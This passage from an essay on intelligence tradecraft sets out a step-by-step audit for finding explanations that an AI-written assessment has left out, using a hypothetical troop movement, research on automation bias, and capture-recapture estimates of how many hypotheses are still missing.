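People also miss a lot, though perhaps not in the same pattern. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors, whereas the AI judges were worse at noticing omissions. This may be because a doctor who has written many such messages knows what a good one should contain. An analyst facing an unfamiliar crisis knows less about what the assessment should contain.

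Many reviewers also trust an AI system's suggestions too much, which researchers call automation bias or overreliance. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Even the most experienced radiologists were right only about 46 per cent of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82 per cent when it was correct. For the least experienced, the figures were 20 and 80 per cent.

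One remedy is to make people form their own view first. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI system's advice on changing a meal's ingredients. In one version, participants had to decide before they saw the advice. In the others, they had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so reviewers would probably complain if a service made them work this way.

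A 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found a drawback to having specialists answer before they see an AI's advice. In it, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it, which is the kind of overcorrection that critics of structured techniques warn about.

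That drawback matters less when the aim is to find missing hypotheses. A radiologist who wrongly rejects the AI's answer may misdiagnose an animal, but a reviewer who clings to an explanation missing from the draft has at least raised it. Writing a list before reading the draft should also keep the draft from narrowing what the reviewer thinks of, as the suggestion of a bakery or a dump narrowed what participants thought of in the Oklahoma experiment.

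This is an inference, because none of these experiments on overreliance asked people to find a missing explanation. An intelligence service could test it with old assessments for which it now knows the true explanation. It would remove that explanation from each draft, have half the reviewers list their own explanations before reading, and count how often each half noticed the omission.

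## Auditing an AI-written assessment, step by step

Suppose an AI analyst has written the paper on the two brigades at the border. It lists an exercise, a coercive signal and an attack as possible explanations, its sources are in order, and it is ready for the minister. An auditor has to find out whether it omits an explanation, without knowing in advance that a crackdown on the miners is another possibility.

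The audit has eight steps. The auditor should not have worked on the paper and should be able to see the raw reporting and the AI analyst's working notes. The costs in the table are guesses for a paper of about ten pages. "Experimental" support comes from experiments on related tasks, since nobody has tested the eight steps together.

| Step | Error it targets | Rough cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
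| 1. List explanations from the evidence before reading the paper | Omitted hypotheses, and reviewers who follow the draft's lead | Half a day per reviewer | Experimental |
| 2. Collect separate lists from people and different models | Gaps in any one author's knowledge | Two hours, plus each person's time | Experimental for people, weaker for models |
| 3. Put the question in several neutral wordings | A wrong or leading question | Under an hour | Mostly plausible |
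| 4. Search the working notes for dropped explanations | Candidate compression | An hour, if the service saved the notes | Mostly plausible |
| 5. Reverse each key assumption | Unexamined assumptions | Two hours | Case history |
| 6. Ask what evidence would separate the new explanation from the old ones | Unfair weighing | An hour, plus any new collection | Case history and probability theory |
| 7. Record why each alternative was kept or rejected | Alternatives that disappear without a reason | A few minutes each | Only plausible |
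| 8. Name who must answer the audit before anyone uses the paper | Findings that nobody acts on | Hours or days of delay | Case history |

### Listing explanations before reading the paper

Two or three reviewers start with the reports and one question, why the brigades moved. Each reviewer lists every explanation the reports could support and hands in the list before reading the paper.

If the auditor gives reviewers only the reports the paper cites, they won't read about the miners' strike and will probably come up with the same three explanations. The auditor should instead gather the past two months of reporting on the brigades and the province, whatever heading analysts filed it under. A reviewer who reads about live ammunition and a strike in the same morning has a good chance of thinking of a crackdown.

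Reviewers make their lists first because of anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to an answer they have already seen. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's estimates stayed closer to a suggested figure when they saw it before the background information rather than after. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites evidence that people working with AI anchor more when they are short of time, as reviewers of urgent papers usually are. Neither finding is about lists of explanations.

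Similar rules have appeared in other fields. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record their own conclusion, evidence and confidence before the software shows them the AI's answer. It leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on AI or reinforces a wrong first answer. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a social science workflow in which researchers must make key decisions before they can see the results.

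The auditor also collects lists from people with different knowledge and from several AI models, and keeps the lists separate until all are in. At least one person should know the country's domestic politics, because a specialist on its army has less reason to think about miners.

Adding models may bring less variety than adding people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 forecasting questions to models from three companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The models were of the GPT-4o generation and gave probabilities rather than lists.

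*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 more recent models on open-ended questions, using 25 measures of similarity, and found that models "say similar things in different words". Between 2024 and 2026, new releases repeated themselves more. They also differed more from one another on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, though the overall meaning of their answers became more alike. If the same is true of explanations, a service will gain more from asking a different model than from asking the same one again. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same company, had the same base architecture or were similar in size, so the auditor should choose models that differ in all three.

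A person should merge the lists, because software can treat two different explanations as one. Programs often compare texts by embedding similarity, a score for how close they are in overall meaning. Qiu and colleagues show a pair of answers that scored 0.85 on this measure, although human raters put their similarity at 2 out of 5. Such a program might merge an attack on the neighbouring country with an attack on the strikers.

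Agreement between the lists is weak evidence if they all draw on the same reports. *A Design Space for Data Agents* (2026), which examines AI systems in a data-analysis contest, points out that answers built on shared evidence also share its errors. If the shared reports leave out the strike, everyone working from them is likely to miss the crackdown.

The auditor then varies the wording of the question put to the models. "What might the government want these brigades to do?" asks for explanations without naming any from the paper. But even a neutral-sounding question can steer the models toward the wrong explanation. "Why has the army sent two brigades to the border?" suggests a foreign purpose, while "Why has the army sent two brigades into the mining province?" describes the same movement but brings the strike to mind. An auditor who tried ten wordings that all said "border" could still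 miss the crackdown.

Rewording changed the models' recommendations in the simulated military crisis described earlier. It may change their lists of explanations too, but that is an inference from a different task.

### Checking the paper against its notes and assumptions

The auditor now reads the paper. Any explanation on the merged list but missing from the paper is a possible omission.

The AI analyst's working notes may contain other explanations. If it raised a crackdown while brainstorming but left it out of the draft, the notes will show this. The auditor can have a model list every explanation in the notes and then check whether each one is in the paper, much like the method that worked best for finding facts missing from medical notes. The service has to arrange in advance for the system to save these notes.

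It is hard to predict how often this search will find anything, because Zhong and colleagues did not count how often models drop explanations. The search will find nothing if the AI analyst never thought of a crackdown. The notes may also be an incomplete record of how the system reached its answer.

Next, the auditor lists the paper's assumptions and considers what would follow if each one were false. The stated ones are easy to find. If the paper assumes that the ammunition report is accurate, for example, reversing that assumption makes an exercise more likely. But the paper would probably never state its assumption that the brigades are preparing to face a foreign opponent, which is the one that hides the possibility of a crackdown.

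One way to find an unstated assumption is to ask what all the listed explanations have in common. In this paper, the army is practising to fight a foreign enemy, threatening one or about to attack one, so every explanation assumes that the opponent is foreign. If it is not, the strikers are an obvious candidate. An auditor who reverses only the stated assumptions would miss this possibility.

Past failures support this step. Analysts assumed that Saddam Hussein would not fully comply with UN resolutions, and in 1973 Israeli analysts assumed that Egypt would attack only to regain all its lost territory. Reversing either assumption would have led towards the truth. But these examples are easy to pick in hindsight. A reviewer at the time would have had many other assumptions to reverse, and most of them were probably true.

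Analogies can also bring in assumptions. Comparing the brigades' move to last autumn's exercise, for example, partly assumes that the move is an exercise too. Handy's *Analogical Reasoning in Intelligence Analysis* offers analysts a method for choosing better analogies. An auditor could simply ask for a second analogy, such as the last time the country used troops against strikers.

### Testing the new explanation and getting an answer

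Suppose the audit has identified the crackdown as a possible explanation. The official responsible for the paper can fairly reply that live ammunition and cancelled leave also fit an attack, so the auditor has to ask what evidence would distinguish the two.

If the border runs along a river, an attacking army may need bridging equipment, while troops sent against strikers would not. Suppose analysts expect to find it before 60 per cent of attacks and 5 per cent of crackdowns. On the earlier figures, a crackdown is about twice as likely as an attack. Finding the equipment would make an attack more than five times as likely as a crackdown. A thorough search that found none would make a crackdown about five times as likely as an attack.

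A satellite image could therefore do more to settle the matter than another week of argument. The CIA passed up a similar chance in 2002 when it declined to get the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The auditor should also ask for evidence from the mining towns, such as whether soldiers are setting up checkpoints there, because collectors who watch only the river will learn little about a crackdown.

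For every alternative, the auditor then records the decision, the reason for it and what would change it. An entry such as "rejected as unlikely" is too vague to check later. For the crackdown, the auditor might write that the paper will include it because it explains the ammunition and fits the strike, and that bridging equipment at the river would count heavily against it.

A written record also makes it harder to quietly delete a weak alternative to satisfy a critic. The case for keeping a record is mostly common sense.

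Finally, a named official with the power to hold the paper back must respond to the audit before the minister sees it. The official can add the crackdown, reject it with a reason, or release the paper with the disagreement marked. The earlier steps mainly help someone raise and develop an alternative, but that alone would not have been enough in Israel in 2023. The service should insist on a reason, because an official could otherwise write "noted" and change nothing. If the minister needs the paper within the hour, the official could release it with a note that the audit is unfinished.

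### Estimating how many explanations are still missing

The separate lists may also help the auditor estimate how many explanations nobody has found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults remain in a document after inspection. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the start of this use to 1992. Using the method on lists of hypotheses is an untested adaptation.

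If two lists contain n₁ and n₂ items and have m items in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose a reviewer lists 8 explanations, a model lists 6, and 4 are on both lists. The reviewer found 4 of the model's 6, or two-thirds. If the two worked independently, the reviewer's 8 are probably about two-thirds of all the explanations, which makes about 12 in total. Together the lists contain 10, so about 2 are missing from both.

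Suppose the reviewer and the model think alike and share 5 explanations instead of 4. The estimated total falls to 9.6, and together they have found 9. The auditor would conclude that the search was nearly complete, even though the extra overlap came only from the reviewer and the model thinking alike. Two AI models could easily mislead an auditor in this way.

The estimate is also too low when some explanations are much harder to think of than others. Suppose there are 12 plausible explanations, and each lister has a 90 per cent chance of naming each of the six obvious ones and a 10 per cent chance of naming each of the six obscure ones. On average, each list has 6 explanations, about 4.9 are on both lists, and the two lists together contain about 7.1 different explanations. The formula then gives a total of about 7.3, which would mean that almost nothing is missing, although about five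 explanations are. The crackdown could well be one of the missing explanations, because it falls between the army specialist's subject and the domestic specialist's.

Software researchers have seen the same bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that software inspections do not fully meet the method's assumptions, which leads it to underestimate the remaining faults. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated 48 combinations of inspectors and faults, 1,000 times each. They recommend a version by Chapman that copes better with small numbers:

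N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

The estimator gives 11.6 for the lists that share 4 explanations and 9.5 for those that share 5. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations, it also generally underestimated the number of faults, but it usually led to better decisions about whether to inspect again than never reinspecting. Their simulated documents had 30 faults each, far more than the number of explanations on most lists. They advise against pairing inspectors with the same specialisation.

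Other studies disagree about how useful the method is. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concluded that no version is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models*, which used real requirements documents written for a student project, found the estimates useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

An auditor with more than two lists can use a formula that depends on how many items are rare. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, applied it to fragments of prompts, some of which they got by asking a language model for suggestions. If the lists contain S different items, of which f₁ appear once and f₂ appear twice, the estimated total is

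N = S + f₁ × (f₁ − 1) ÷ [2 × (f₂ + 1)]

If five lists contain 9 different explanations, with 4 appearing once and 2 appearing twice, the estimated total is 11. Spangher and colleagues caution that the estimate covers only explanations the same sampling process could still find. If none of the five listers would ever connect a strike with the army, the estimate will not include the crackdown.

The estimate also depends on how explanations are counted. Splitting "attack" into "raid" and "invasion" changes the totals, as does including implausible explanations. If 2 of the reviewer's 8 explanations are nonsense that the model did not list, removing them cuts the estimated total from 12 to 9, of which the model and reviewer have together found 8. The auditor should therefore remove duplicates and implausible entries before counting.

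In an example from *Context Engineering* (2026), an AI system had noticed none of the 12 defects that a reviewer later found in its work. Chapman's formula estimates a total of 12, which would mean that no defects remained. This result is misleading because the AI's empty list gives almost no information about what the reviewer missed.

Auditors have reason to keep looking when the estimate is well above the number of explanations found, but an estimate close to that number is not a reason to stop, because the estimate is a minimum. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies similar methods to the study of music, also takes the result to mean that "there is at least that much to discover".

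### How the audit compares with published proposals

The closest published proposal is *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), which appeared in the CIA's journal in June. Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, recommends that analysts disclose which parts of a paper AI contributed and which prompts they used. Pfaff also recommends that intelligence services protect dissent and alternative analysis, use several models together with human judgement, and train analysts in AI's weaknesses. The remaining recommendations are to keep audit logs, add validation steps and review cases in which AI-derived judgements led to mistakes.

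Several of these measures would help an auditor. The disclosed prompts might show that someone had asked the AI analyst only about an invasion, and the logs might contain an explanation it had dropped. But disclosing that AI had written the paper would not be enough in the border case, because the minister would still see only three explanations. A review after the event would come too late for that minister, though it could help the next one. Pfaff also does not say who must respond when a check finds a problem.

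A Belfer Center (2024) report considers whether AI can meet Directive 203's standards on assumptions and alternatives, and calls for an update to the directive "so it's clear who owns the analysis". If an official already owns the analysis, that official is the natural choice to answer an audit.

Other writers want broader changes. Schlickenmaier, in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, proposes new investments and policies to help intelligence services keep up with technology. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* argues that modern tradecraft should turn data into insight decision-makers can use. Another article in The Cipher Brief proposes rethinking the whole process from collection to dissemination. Speed and relevance are reasonable goals, but a service that produces more papers will have less time to audit each one. It may have to reserve the full audit for papers that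 could lead to a major decision.

Official practice is still developing. According to The Cipher Brief, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis says analysts are already experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite insights from AI.

### Whether audits flood readers with weak alternatives

Pfaff warns that generative models produce "many convincing-but-wrong hypotheses". An audit that collects lists from several models could leave a minister with twenty explanations, most of them poor. This objection is serious because longer lists can inflate probabilities, and officials who receive a long list of objections with every paper will soon stop reading the objections.

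The auditor can prevent much of this by not showing the minister the long list. An alternative should appear in the main text only if the evidence supports it and it could change the minister's decision. The crackdown qualifies because it could affect whether the minister mobilises. A parade rehearsal might explain why the brigades moved, but it would not explain the live ammunition, so it can stay in the audit record with that reason.

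The auditor can also ask everyone who proposes an explanation to say what evidence would test it. Zhong and colleagues required models to supply evidence or checks with each hypothesis, and found that the strongest models stood out for producing more distinct explanations, not just more explanations. The auditor should ask for a possible test rather than existing proof, because a well-hidden deception may have left no evidence yet.

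Shortening the list from ten explanations to four brings back some of the original risk, because whoever does it might cut the crackdown. A person should make these cuts, because AI models have done poorly at choosing between proposals when there is no answer key to check them against. If that person wrongly cuts the crackdown, it will still be in the record, where the official who answers the audit can question the decision.

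The auditor must also be free to report that a paper needs no changes. If the auditor demands another explanation every time, officials will learn as little from the demand as from a devil's advocate who always disagrees.
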